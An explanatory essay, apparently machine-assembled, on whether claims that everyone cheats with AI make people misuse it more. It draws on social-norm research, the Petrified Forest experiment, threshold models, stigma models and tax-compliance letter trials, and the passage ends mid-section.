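# Does believing that everyone misuses AI make people misuse it more?

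## What is a descriptive norm, and what counts as AI misuse?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, teachers, journalists and students have often said that "everyone" now uses AI dishonestly, usually meaning students. People tend to follow what they think others do. If that holds for AI, telling people that everybody cheats may lead to more cheating, whether or not the claim is accurate.

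Some people claim outright that every student cheats with AI. In June 2026, *'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Roberto Serrano, a professor at Brown University, had switched to take-home exams after a mass shooting and then discovered mass cheating. A writer who had left a well-ranked university the year before responded with a post, *Every student is cheating with AI*, that went well beyond the Brown case: "Every single one. Nobody doesn't cheat." A year earlier, *New York* magazine's news site, Intelligencer, had run *Everyone Is Cheating Their Way Through College*. That article cites a January 2023 survey in which nearly 90 percent of 1,000 college students had used ChatGPT to help with homework. But help with homework can include asking for an explanation of something the lecturer went through too fast.

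### Use and misuse

AI misuse means using AI in a way that a rule forbids, or passing off its output as one's own work where others expect disclosure. Lawful and open use isn't misuse, however heavy it is. A student who has a chatbot write an essay in a course that bans chatbots misuses AI. So does a consultant who presents a generated report as her own analysis when the contract calls for disclosure. A student who asks the same chatbot to explain a proof, in a course whose teacher recommends it, does not. (People who work on AI policy often keep the word for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, which are a different subject.)

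This definition ties misuse to rules, and the rules vary a great deal. Igor Chirikov, who led a survey of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American public universities, told Maya L. Kapoor of UC Berkeley that some teachers allow AI for everything, including exams, while others ban it completely. The same act can therefore be misuse in one class and allowed in another. A student can also break a rule without noticing. Chirikov pointed out that a web search now returns an AI summary, and that some grammar tools can rewrite a whole piece with one click. Gecker (2025), in *ChatGPT bans evolve into ‘AI literacy’*, described colleges as scrambling to answer the question "what is cheating?"

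Surveys often measure AI use, and readers then mistake the figure for misuse, though the two can differ widely. In *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) found that 94% of the British undergraduates they polled used generative AI to help with assessed work, while 12% put AI-generated text directly into it. Many of the 94% used it because their university encourages or requires it. Even the 12% isn't a count of misuse, since a course may permit generated text if the student acknowledges it.

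### Two kinds of norm, and some stolen wood

A descriptive norm is what people believe others do, while an injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. The post about universal cheating makes a claim of each kind: "Everyone's cheating with AI. There is no stigma." Someone could accept the descriptive claim but reject the injunctive one, believing that most students cheat and that most also look down on cheating.

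The standard demonstration that the two norms can conflict comes from Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where fossil wood lies in the open. A sign there used to tell visitors that thieves were vandalising their heritage every day, taking 14 tons a year, mostly a small piece at a time. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suspected that the sign encouraged theft. According to *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006), deploring how many people steal also conveys the message "Look at all the people who are doing it."

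They tested this with four norm messages, which tell people what others do or approve of in order to change behaviour. The researchers laid 20 pieces of petrified wood in chosen spots along each of three paths and put a sign with one of the messages at the entrance. (The wood came from the park's "conscience pile", pieces that remorseful visitors had mailed back.) Each sign also had a picture illustrating its message. The sign about past thefts, for example, showed three visitors taking wood. After two hours, the researchers counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. They repeated this over five weekends, with 2,655 visitors.

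| Words on the sign | Norm it points to | Pieces taken | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | Descriptive, negative wording | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood" | Descriptive, positive wording | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | Injunctive, positive wording | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
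| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | Injunctive, negative wording | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |

(Cialdini and colleagues reported percentages, from which the counts follow. A rainstorm cost them one two-hour block with the "many past visitors" sign, hence 240.)

Visitors who passed the sign closest to the park's own took nearly five times as much wood as visitors who passed the plain "please don't" sign. The theft rate was 7.92% with that sign and 4.00% with the other three combined, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.012).

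The result is weaker than its fame suggests, however. The natural comparison is with the sign about the honest majority, and that difference, 7.92% against 5.00%, could easily be chance (p = 0.166). Only 55 pieces went missing in the whole experiment, and the statistical tests treat each piece as a separate event, although one visitor can take several. Most importantly, the researchers never left a path without a sign. They showed that a sign deploring theft works worse than one forbidding it, but not that it works worse than no sign.

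A sister experiment did include that comparison, and its results complicate the popular version of the story. Patricia Winter, one of Cialdini's co-authors, used the same four kinds of wording to keep hikers on the trails in Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks, and added a condition with only the park's usual signs. *The impact of normative message types on off-trail hiking* (Winter, 2006) found that "many past visitors have gone off the established paths" did worst of the four messages and "please don't" did best. According to Land and Water Partnership's *Shaping Pro-Environment Behaviors*, 18.7% of hikers strayed after the "many past visitors" sign and 5.1% after "please don't", but 30.9% strayed with no added sign. Perhaps the "many past visitors" sign still reminded hikers that a rule existed.

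A sign that laments bad behaviour can thus lead to more of it than a better sign would, but still less than having no sign. Likewise, whether complaining about AI cheating causes more cheating depends on what the complaining is compared with.

Cialdini's team took their results to the Arizona park's administrators, who kept the wording about the scale of the theft because visitors had told rangers in interviews that this information would make them less likely to steal. People may be poor judges of what sways them, so a survey that asks students whether their classmates' conduct affects their own is weak evidence either way.

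### Perceived prevalence and actual prevalence

Perceived prevalence is how common a person thinks a behaviour is, which may differ from how common it is. The park is an example. Cialdini and colleagues accepted the official estimate of the losses, but noted that fewer than 5% of visitors took wood when they had the chance, which still makes a lot of thefts among about a million visitors a year. Park staff later began to doubt the estimate itself. According to CBS News' *On The Trail*, rangers had long spoken of losing a ton of wood a month, until they asked around and realised that nobody knew where the number came from. William Parker, the park's palaeontologist, then compared new photographs with historic ones of the same spots. Smithsonian magazine's *Protecting Arizona’s Petrified Forest Can Be as Easy as Taking a Hike* reported that the sites looked mostly the same, and that some of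 the "missing" wood may simply lie under paved walkways. Local public radio station KNAU reported that staff took down the signs about rampant theft. A misperception is a belief about how common a behaviour is that differs from the true figure, and the people who ran the park had held one for years, even though they were well placed to know.

Surveys of how much AI misuse people think there is can easily be reported as surveys of how much there is. In a survey from early 2026, Pew Research Center found that 59% of American teenagers thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*, presented this as a sign of how alarmingly chatbots had spread through high schools. But the survey didn't measure how many teenagers cheat. The New York Times pointed out in *More than half of teens use chatbots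 for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) that Pew didn't ask respondents whether they had used chatbots to write essays or generate other assignments.

Three known habits of mind and of survey-taking can separate what people believe or report from what is so.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group systematically misjudge one another's attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) repeats an older description of it, "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes." In Daniel Katz's survey from around 1930, most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet most voted to keep them out, because those in favour thought they were outnumbered. An AI example would be a class in which most students privately dislike handing in chatbot essays, hear nobody object, and conclude that nobody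 else minds.

Projection, which psychologists also call false consensus, is judging how common a behaviour is from one's own conduct. The Pew survey contains a possible case: Education Week (2026) reported that three-quarters of the teenagers who used chatbots for their own schoolwork thought that peers cheated with AI at least sometimes, against six in ten of all teenagers. (Only possible, because teenagers who use chatbots may also go to schools where more people cheat, and may simply see more of it.)

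Projection and pluralistic ignorance are easy to confuse. Suppose three of ten students misuse AI. Those three guess that eight in ten do, and the other seven guess five in ten. The average guess is (3 × 8 + 7 × 5) ÷ 10 = 5.9, nearly double the true number. This error in the group's average is pluralistic ignorance, while projection is the gap between the misusers' guess of eight and the others' guess of five. Projection can also occur without pluralistic ignorance. If the three guess that everyone misuses AI and the seven guess that no one does, projection is as strong as it can be and every student is wrong, but the average guess is exactly three, which is correct.

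Researchers usually don't know how many students in a real class use AI, so they mostly ask students about themselves. The answers are subject to social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. The Hechinger Report describes a University of Chicago study in which far more undergraduates said that the average student used AI than said they used it themselves. Alex Kale, a co-author of the study, suspects that shame kept some of them from admitting it, even anonymously. In a separate survey by the same team, students compared admitting AI use to admitting to being "lazy", which conflicts with the claim that there is no stigma. Kale's team also suggested that students may overestimate how many classmates rely on ChatGPT because they see it open on laptop screens and hear people talk about it. A self–peer gap like this, the difference between what respondents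 report about themselves and about their peers, fits either explanation or a mixture of both.

### The prediction, in three links

Norm research predicts that the claim "everyone misuses AI" increases misuse. This combines three predictions, and each needs its own evidence.

- **From claim to belief.** People who hear that everyone misuses AI come to think misuse more common than they did before.
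- **From belief to conduct.** People who think misuse common misuse AI more than they otherwise would.
- **From belief to standards.** People and institutions that think misuse common change what they count as acceptable, and institutions rewrite their rules to suit.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A student may read the headline and discount it because she knows her classmates. She may believe it and still write her own essay. A university may redesign all its exams because it believes cheating is universal, while its students behave just as they did the year before. The wood experiment measured the effect of the sign on theft, but nobody asked the visitors how many others they thought were stealing.

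Hearing that AI misuse is common could increase misuse even if the claim is true. If eight students in ten misuse AI, hearing so may lead the other two to misuse it too. If the true figure is two in ten, the claim could do more harm, and giving students the accurate figure might help. But accurate figures can also produce a boomerang effect, in which people who behaved better than average drift towards the average.

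*Every student is cheating with AI* relies on two of the links without presenting them as predictions. It lists the fact that everyone does it among the reasons cheating with AI is so common, which is the step from belief to conduct. It also advises universities to plan on the understanding that "everyone is bending the rules", which is the step from belief to standards.

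## How could believing that misuse is common make it more common?

A student who comes to believe that most of her classmates misuse AI could start misusing it too, for at least five reasons. She may assume that common behavior is acceptable. She may fear that she won't get a good grade if she works honestly. She may think that the university can't catch so many people, or that nobody will think less of her. She may also use the belief to excuse something she already wanted to do. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but each depends on its own conditions, so a change that removes one can leave the others.

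### What is common seems acceptable

People tend to assume that most people approve of what most people do. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas used the implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort paired ideas, and found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". In later experiments, their participants inferred that common behavior was approved of and that approved behavior was common. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, concluded from nine experiments that people use commonness as a rule of thumb for judging whether something is right.

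Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, ran six studies with 2,671 participants. They told people that either 20% or 80% of others did a certain thing, and asked for their views before and after. People who heard 80% came to think that others approved of it more, and people who heard 20% came to think that others approved of it less, but their own moral judgments barely changed. If AI misuse works the same way, a headline about universal cheating could create pluralistic ignorance, in which each student's own view stays the same but each believes that the others have become more accepting of cheating.

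The participants' stated intentions also shifted, partly because they now thought others approved, but nobody observed what they did afterward. The 80% figure had a larger effect than the 20% figure, which suggests that hearing that cheating is rare may not fully undo the effect of hearing that it is common.

Participants revised their views less for harmful acts, such as stealing or mocking someone, than for questions of fairness or convention. AI misuse could fall into either group, so a student who sees it as breaking one lecturer's rules should be easier to sway than one who sees it as harming her classmates. Deutchman and colleagues suggest that people are influenced most by others' conduct when they are unsure what is appropriate, and students whose courses each have a different AI policy have reason to be unsure. A clear rule, with the reason for it, should therefore weaken this route,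 as should knowing that most classmates disapprove.

Surveys alone can't establish that thinking a behaviour is common leads people to find it justified. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* covers more than 35,000 people in 31 European Values Study countries, who rated eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes. The more common people thought a behaviour was, the more justified they tended to find it. But people who cheat on their taxes may well think cheating is both common and justified because they do it themselves (projection). Or people may already think something is fine and infer that it must be common.

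### Fear of losing out

Where rewards depend on rank, other people's cheating costs the honest. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gives college as an example. When more of a generation gets degrees, a person without one finds it harder to get a suitable job, so some people enrol to avoid falling behind. The result can be a rat race, in which each person adopts something to keep up with others, though most would prefer that nobody had it. (Experiments on what parents would pay for AI tools bear on this.)

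In a course where the top 20 of 100 students get an A, a student who would come 15th on honest work doesn't need to cheat to get one if nobody else cheats. But if she thinks ten students below her will overtake her by misusing a chatbot, she expects to come 25th, and misusing one herself looks like a way to protect her grade.

A student who would come 25th if nobody misused AI has the opposite incentive. Using a chatbot may lift him into the top 20 if nobody else misuses AI, but only keeps him 25th if everybody does. So students with a place to lose are more tempted to misuse AI when they believe everyone else does, while those hoping to take a place can be less tempted. The overall effect depends on how many students are in each position, and perhaps on whether people mind losing a grade more than they enjoy gaining one.

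Other people's misuse puts almost no competitive pressure on students who are marked against a fixed standard, because a classmate's chatbot essay doesn't lower their marks. Similarly, a consultant competing for a single promotion has more to fear from colleagues' undisclosed AI use than one on a fixed pay scale. The pressure also disappears if AI output doesn't earn better marks than the student's own work.

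### A lower chance of getting caught

Granovetter points out that the larger a riot, the smaller each rioter's chance of arrest. The same can happen wherever the authorities can handle only a limited number of cases. If a university's integrity office can investigate 20 cases a term, it can reach one in five misusers when there are 100 of them, but only one in 20 when there are 400. A student who thinks that everybody misuses AI may conclude that she is unlikely to be caught.

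Galbiati and Zanella (2012), in *The tax evasion social multiplier*, studied audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals in Italy. When something directly raised tax evasion, the eventual rise was about three times the initial one. They attribute this to overstretched auditors and say it holds only until the authorities adjust their auditing resources.

According to *Crime rates and expected sanctions*, though, a higher crime rate can either raise or lower the punishment an offender can expect, by varying amounts. A university that believes cheating is universal may hire more investigators or move its exams back into exam halls. Granovetter allows for cautious people who would join a riot once half the crowd had joined, but leave once more than 90% had, for fear that so large a riot would bring reprisals.

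Believing that misuse is common also shouldn't make students feel safer when their risk of getting caught doesn't depend on how many others misuse AI, as when a lecturer questions every student in person about their essay. Where the risk does depend on numbers, a false belief about them may not last, because some of the people who hold it will get caught. If 20 people get caught however many misuse AI, a student who thinks 400 are misusing it when only 100 are will put her risk at one in 20 when it is really one in five.

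### Less stigma

Misusing AI may become less shameful as more people do it. *Laws and Norms*, by the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025), gives a model in which this can be true, false or true only up to a point.

In their model each person has a hidden character, v, which measures how much he cares about doing the right thing. People with v above some cutoff v\* do it, and the rest don't. Others can't see anyone's character, only what he does, so they judge him by the average of the group he has joined. Apply this to AI misuse, with abstaining as the right thing to do. The reputation a person loses by misusing AI is then

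Δ(v\*) = μ × [average v of abstainers − average v of misusers]

where μ is the weight people put on their reputation. Bénabou and Tirole call the abstainers' average honor and the misusers' average stigma. What deters a person is the gap between them.

As misuse spreads, the cutoff rises and the least scrupulous abstainers start misusing AI. Their switch raises the average scrupulousness of both groups, because they were less scrupulous than the remaining abstainers but are more scrupulous than the existing misusers. Misusers therefore look better than before, as one would expect, but so do abstainers, and the gap between them can widen or narrow.

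If character is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap in average character between abstainers and misusers is the same however common misuse is. If people with character below a cutoff c misuse AI, misusers average c/2 and abstainers average (1 + c)/2, so the gap is always one half. When 10% misuse AI, abstainers average 0.55 and misusers 0.05. When 90% do, the averages are 0.95 and 0.45. In such a population, stigma measured by this gap doesn't fall as misuse spreads.

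Other populations behave differently. The table gives the gap (with μ = 1) for the even spread and for two lopsided ones. In the first lopsided population, the number of people at each level of character rises in proportion to v, so most are scrupulous. In the second, the number falls linearly as v rises, so most are unscrupulous.

| Share who misuse AI | Character spread evenly | Most people scrupulous | Few people scrupulous |
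|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Stigma fades as misuse spreads if most people are scrupulous, and grows if few are. Bénabou and Tirole think the most natural case is that most people are moderately scrupulous and few are very good or very bad. In that case, the difference in reputation between people who do something and people who don't is largest when almost everyone or almost no one does it. Someone who commits a serious crime looks terrible because almost everyone refrains, and someone who gives a kidney to a stranger looks wonderful because almost nobody does. When behavior is more evenly split, an act reveals little about the person. On this account, the claim that half of all students cheat should weaken stigma more than the claim that all of them do, because a student who stayed honest when everyone else cheated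 would look admirable.

The University of Chicago surveys suggest that stigma may persist even when people believe AI use is common, since students there still compared admitting AI use to admitting laziness.

Reputation can deter misuse only where others can tell who has done it, and nobody sees a student paste in an AI-written paragraph at home. But Bénabou and Tirole note that people also judge their own character by their conduct, so pride and shame can deter misuse even in private. Neither reputation nor self-image does much to deter a student who keeps her misuse secret and doesn't much mind what it says about her, so learning that others do it too can't make misuse much more attractive to her in this way.

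### A ready excuse

The routes described so far change the consequences a student expects from misuse, or how she thinks others view it. Believing that misuse is common can also give her an excuse to break a rule she still agrees with.

The sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, wanted to know why young delinquents did this. The delinquents often felt guilt when caught, and they admired honest people, which would make no sense if they had simply rejected society's rules. According to Sykes and Matza, delinquents treat those rules as having exceptions, and learn justifications that extend the exceptions to themselves. They call these justifications techniques of neutralization and list five, each of which would fit AI misuse easily enough:

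- **Denial of responsibility.** "The deadlines left me no choice."
- **Denial of injury.** "Nobody gets hurt by a chatbot essay."
- **Denial of the victim.** "A lecturer who sets such pointless work has it coming."
- **Condemnation of the condemners.** "The staff use it for their marking."
- **Appeal to higher loyalties.** "I was helping a friend who would have failed."

Later researchers have added excuses close to "everyone does it", which isn't on the list. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018) sorts 1,251 excuses from the literature into 60 types. One is the "claim of normalcy", an appeal to what others do or would do. Others are comparing oneself with people who behave worse, asking "Why should I be the first?" because behaving well alone seems pointless, and complaining that life is a rat race in which everyone is corrupt.

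Whether such excuses cause misconduct depends on when people think of them. Sykes and Matza argued that they come before the act and make it possible. If people think of them only afterwards, to feel better, then "everyone does it" is a result of misuse, not a cause. Kaptein and van Helvoort report that this question has been the main obstacle for the theory. They leave it aside and treat excuses made before and after the act alike.

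They also describe people as moving from one excuse to another when the first fails, which raises a doubt about the remedy. If they are right, a student who learns that most of her classmates are honest can blame the deadlines or the pointless assignment instead, so correcting her belief may change her excuse without changing her behaviour. This route shouldn't apply to someone who sees nothing wrong with misuse, because she has no guilt to neutralise.

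### From one student to a whole class

Granovetter's threshold model shows how such individual reactions add up. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must be doing something before he joins in. This single number reflects everything that affects his decision, including his fear of losing out, his sense of the risk and his excuses.

His example is a crowd of 100 people. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will join after one other person has, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs one other is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least two others to go first. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

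To apply this to AI, let x be the share of students that people believe misuse AI, and y the true share. Then y = F(x), where F(x) is the share of students whose threshold is x or lower. In Granovetter's model, people respond to the true share a moment earlier, because people in a crowd can see who is rioting. Students mostly can't see one another misusing AI, so they respond to the share they believe is misusing it. If beliefs were accurate, x would equal y, and misuse would settle at a level where F(y) = y.

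Suppose that F is a straight line, y = a + bx. Here a is the share who misuse AI whatever others do, and b is how many percentage points misuse rises for each point added to the believed share. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of students misuse AI while people believe that 50% do. Then 20 = a + 50b.

If b is 0.2, a must be 10. If everyone then learned the true figure of 20%, misuse would fall to 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14%. If they learned that new figure, it would fall to 12.8%, and with further updates it would settle at a/(1 − b) = 12.5%. If b is 0.1, a is 15, and accurate beliefs would settle misuse at about 16.7%. b can't exceed 0.4, because a, the percentage of students who would misuse AI even if they thought no one else did, would then be negative. At exactly 0.4, a is zero, and accurate beliefs would eventually end misuse.

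The same two figures, 20% and 50%, therefore fit any story from "the false belief does nothing" to "the false belief does everything". A survey that finds a large gap between perceived and actual misuse can't tell how much harm the gap does without some estimate of b. (For comparison, a multiplier of 3 like the one in the Italian tax study would mean a b of two-thirds, though that study concerned hidden income and not a share of people.)

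Now suppose people fully believe the claim that "everyone does it", so x rises to 100%. Misuse rises from 20% to 30% if b is 0.2, and to 25% if b is 0.1. The claim increases misuse, but to nowhere near 100%, and misuse gradually falls again once people learn the real figures.

The outcome can be very different if many students have similar thresholds. Suppose that out of 100 students, 15 misuse AI whatever others do, 35 never would, and the other 50 have thresholds spread evenly between 30% and 50%. F is then flat, climbs steeply and goes flat again, like a stretched S.

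| Share people believe misuse AI | Share who then do |
|---|---|
| 15% | 15% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 45% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 65% | 65% |
| 100% | 65% |

Beliefs can now settle at two levels where they are accurate, 15% and 65%, with a tipping point at 40%. If people believe that 35% misuse AI, 27.5% will, and as they learn this the share falls back to 15%. If they believe 45% do, 52.5% will, and the share rises to 65%.

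Suppose 15% of a class misuses AI, and a run of headlines convinces everyone that half the class does. The belief is false at first, but it becomes true because it leads more students to misuse AI, raising the share to 65%. Publishing the accurate figure no longer helps, because that figure is now 65%. Reversing the change would require bringing the believed share below 40%, either by persuading students of something false or by changing their thresholds.

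For this to happen, F has to rise by more than one point per point somewhere, as it does here between 30% and 50%. The closest evidence on how steep F really is comes from measured peer effects in cheating. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling reached the same conclusion as Granovetter at about the same time. Granovetter also found that this can happen when thresholds follow a bell curve. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, the riot stops at about six people when thresholds vary little, but jumps to nearly everyone once their standard deviation passes 12.2.

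Three details of the model bear on AI misuse in particular.

Overestimating misuse matters most among students who don't yet misuse AI. If students who misuse AI guess that 80% of students do, and the rest guess 50%, the 80% guess creates no new misusers, because those students already misuse AI. People tend to assume that others behave as they do (projection), so misusers tend to make the largest overestimates. The average guess in a survey therefore overstates the pressure on honest students.

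People may be influenced more by their friends than by headlines. Granovetter gives the example of a man who will join a riot once half the crowd is rioting. If 48 of 100 people are rioting and he knows none of them, he stays out. But if he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and each friend counts double, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. By the same reasoning, a student with honest friends can read that everyone cheats and feel no pressure to do it.

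Chance can also make similar groups behave differently. Granovetter supposes that crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a city where thresholds are distributed as in his first example. In about half of these crowds (51%), at most one person riots, because nobody with a threshold of zero turned up, or nobody with a threshold of one. Two seminar groups could differ just as widely in AI misuse even if their students were equally honest.

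Granovetter says his threshold model is uninteresting if nearly all thresholds are at 0% or 100%. Some students would then misuse AI regardless of what others do and the rest never would, so headlines about widespread misuse could not change either group's behavior.

### What a study could observe

Surveys of what people believe and do can't separate these routes, or even show that belief influences conduct. An experiment can do both by giving some students, chosen at random, a higher figure for misuse than others and recording what they do afterwards. Each route would produce a different pattern of behaviour.

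| Route | Where the higher figure should matter most | What should change along with misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Common seems acceptable | Courses with vague or conflicting AI rules | Students think classmates approve more; their own moral view barely moves |
| Fear of losing out | Courses that grade on a curve, among students just above a grade boundary | Students expect honest work to earn a lower rank |
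| Lower chance of getting caught | Places where staff can follow up only a few cases | Students put their own risk lower |
| Less stigma | Work whose AI use others can detect | Students expect milder judgment and admit misuse more readily |
| Ready excuse | Students who think misuse is wrong | Students feel less guilt and mention others' conduct before they act |

The setting can rule out some explanations in advance. In a pass/fail course with a fixed standard, nobody loses a place to a classmate who cheats. If the work is also anonymous, misuse can't affect a student's reputation, though it can still affect how she sees herself. If students who think misuse is more common still misuse AI more, and don't see less risk in it, the likelier cause is inferred approval or a ready excuse. Students' views of their classmates can help distinguish these two. A student who infers approval thinks her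 classmates no longer mind misuse, while one with an excuse may think they mind as much as she does.

Some of these effects could reverse as the share of students believed to misuse AI grows. If stigma deters misuse, and most students' character is near the middle with fewer at either extreme, raising the believed share from 10% to 50% should increase misuse, and raising it from 50% to 95% should reduce it. The risk of getting caught could produce the same pattern if students expect a crackdown once misuse looks universal. An experiment that uses only two figures, such as 20% and 80%, could miss both the rise and the fall and find no effect.

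If researchers told different groups that anywhere from 10% to 90% of people misuse AI, misuse would rise steadily with the figure under the straight line, but sharply over a short range of figures under the S-shaped curve. Under the S-shaped curve, otherwise similar courses would also tend to cluster at either a high or a low level of misuse, with few in between.

Where an experiment isn't possible, researchers could look at timing by asking the same students several times over a year whether they misuse AI and how many others they think do. If belief drives conduct, a student's estimate should rise before she starts misusing AI. If she is projecting her own conduct onto others, it should rise afterwards.

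## What do field studies of tax and bribery show?

Tax offices can cheaply run experiments that are hard to run on AI misuse, because they already write to everyone, can change a sentence in some of the letters, and can see who pays. Nearly all their trials tell people that others behave well. A few studies, mostly of bribery, tell people that others behave badly, which is closer to the claim that everyone cheats with AI.

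### One sentence in a reminder letter

The best-known trials took place in the United Kingdom. Employers there deduct most income tax from wages, but around ten million people, many of them self-employed, file a return and pay the tax themselves. In August 2011 the tax authority, HMRC, was due to write to 101,471 people who had missed the July deadline and owed between £400 and £100,000. Hallsworth, List and colleagues split them at random into six groups (*The Behavioralist As Tax Collector*, 2017). One group got the standard reminder, and the other five got the same letter with a short message added.

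Two of the messages were about public services such as hospitals and roads, and the other three were norm messages. One said "Nine out of ten people pay their tax on time", and another said the same of people "in the UK". The third repeated the UK sentence and added that the reader was "currently in the very small minority" who hadn't paid yet.

After 23 days, 35.8% of the people who got the standard letter had paid at least part of their debt. The plain norm message raised this by 1.3 percentage points, the UK version by 2.1 and the "small minority" version by 5.1. The 5.1 figure, which people usually quote, comes from an analysis that adjusts for age, sex and size of debt. Without the adjustment the gain is 3.8 points, and Hallsworth and colleagues use 3.8 to calculate how much money the message brought in. The adjustment barely changes the results for the other messages, so 3.8 is probably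 the safer estimate.

Getting a letter at all mattered more than what it said about other people. HMRC posted the letters over several days, and 9.6% of people sent the first letters paid within eight days, compared with 2.5% of those whose letters were still on the way.

The gains also shrank. HMRC kept chasing the debts with more letters and then phone calls, and by day 70 about 80% of the standard-letter group had paid. The "small minority" group was then only 1.0 percentage point ahead, so the sentence mostly made people pay sooner.

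Everyone in the trial had already told HMRC what they earned. HMRC knew who they were and how much they owed, and could eventually seize their belongings. Because the trial studied late payment of known debts, it gives little evidence about hiding income, the part of tax behaviour that most resembles AI misuse.

### Do people follow what others do or what others approve of?

A year later the same team ran a second trial on 119,527 late payers, testing 13 messages against a standard letter. The "small minority" message worked again, with a gain of 4.2 percentage points. The trial also compared descriptive norms with injunctive ones, which drew on a survey in which 88% of British adults agreed that everyone should pay their tax on time. The table gives the gain over the standard letter for most of the messages, in percentage points.

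| What the added message said | Gain after 23 days | Gain after 70 days |
|---|---|---|
| The great majority in the UK pay on time | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| The great majority in your area pay on time | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Most people with a debt like yours have paid by now | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Both of the last two | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| You are in the very small minority who haven't paid | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Nine out of ten pay on time, and you are in that minority | 4.2 | 2.0 |
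| Everyone should pay on time | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| The great majority agree that everyone should | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Nine out of ten agree that everyone should | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 88% agree that everyone should | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| We are charging you interest | 3.9 | 0.6 |

Hallsworth and colleagues conclude that descriptive norms beat injunctive ones by 1.44 points on average. That is the gap between the six descriptive messages in the first rows, which average 3.4, and the four injunctive ones in the next rows, which average 2.0. But the wording favoured the descriptive messages, since several mention the reader's own area, debt or standing and none of the injunctive ones do. The fairest comparison is probably between "the great majority pay" and "the great majority agree", where the gap is 0.8 points and could easily be chance. By day 70 the advantage has gone, with the descriptive messages averaging 1.4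 points and the injunctive ones 1.7. So the trial is decent evidence that saying what others do gets quicker payment, but weak evidence that it works better in the longer run than saying what others think is right.

The fifth row shows that telling people they were in a small minority worked as well without the "nine out of ten" figure as with it. Perhaps readers inferred that most people pay, or perhaps they took the sentence as a warning that HMRC was watching them.

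To test this, the team showed some of the letters, reworded for the United States, to 231 people in a Chicago laboratory and asked how threatened they felt, from 0 to 10. The plain "nine out of ten" letter scored 1.7 and the "small minority" letter 5.2. The volunteers didn't think either letter made getting caught clearly more likely, so the threat they felt was vague. Still, a message that works partly by making people feel watched is a poor test of whether they copy others.

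The "nine out of ten" and "small minority" message raised payment by 7.4 percentage points among people who had not paid late in the previous two years, but by only 1.4 points among those who had, which could be chance. If AI misuse is similar, telling students that most of their classmates don't misuse AI would have the most effect on those who have misused it once and the least on those who misuse it all the time.

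### Letters about hidden income

The closest tax parallel to undetected AI misuse is under-reporting income, and Minnesota's tax department tested a letter about that in the 1990s. In a 1993 telephone survey, 27% of respondents thought more than half of taxpayers under-reported their income by $500 or more, and another 22% put the share between 21% and 50%. The department wrote to about 20,000 randomly chosen taxpayers to tell them that such beliefs were wrong, because people who file returns pay 93% of the income tax they owe without being forced to.

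The letter doesn't quite correct the belief, because the survey asked what share of people cheat and the letter gave the share of tax due that is collected. If half of all taxpayers each hid a little, the department could still collect 93% of what was due.

*The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 2007) reports that people who got the letter declared slightly more income than people who didn't, though only one of the three differences was statistically significant. The result surprised the department, which repeated the experiment the following year. This time the median taxpayer in the letter group declared $1,411 more than the year before, compared with $1,206 more in the control group. State tax paid rose by $86 in the letter group and $71 in the control group, so the letter brought in about $15 per person in state tax and cost about $1 to send. A second letter to people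 who had already received one had no further effect.

Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?*, analysed what appears to be the first of these experiments and found little evidence of an overall effect, although the letters did seem to affect some groups of taxpayers. They compared changes in income and tax between the groups, while Coleman compared ranks because a few people's incomes had changed enormously. Among those who got the first letter, declared taxable income rose by $2,390 on average, with a standard deviation of $79,182. With so much variation, two reasonable methods can disagree about a small effect. The second experiment makes it more likely that there was an effect, but it was small, even though the survey suggested that many Minnesotans had a mistaken belief to correct.

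### Good news that did nothing, or worse

*Tax Compliance and Enforcement in the Pampas* (Castro and Scartascini, 2013) reports an experiment with 2011 property tax bills in Junín, Argentina. About 23,000 taxpayers were randomly assigned to get an ordinary bill or one with one of three messages. The norm message asked whether the reader knew that only three in ten taxpayers didn't pay, and then, "What about you?" It was printed next to seven large figures and three small ones. This message had no effect on average. Another message, which gave the interest on an unpaid debt and warned of legal action, with a picture of a gavel, raised the payment rate by nearly five percentage points.

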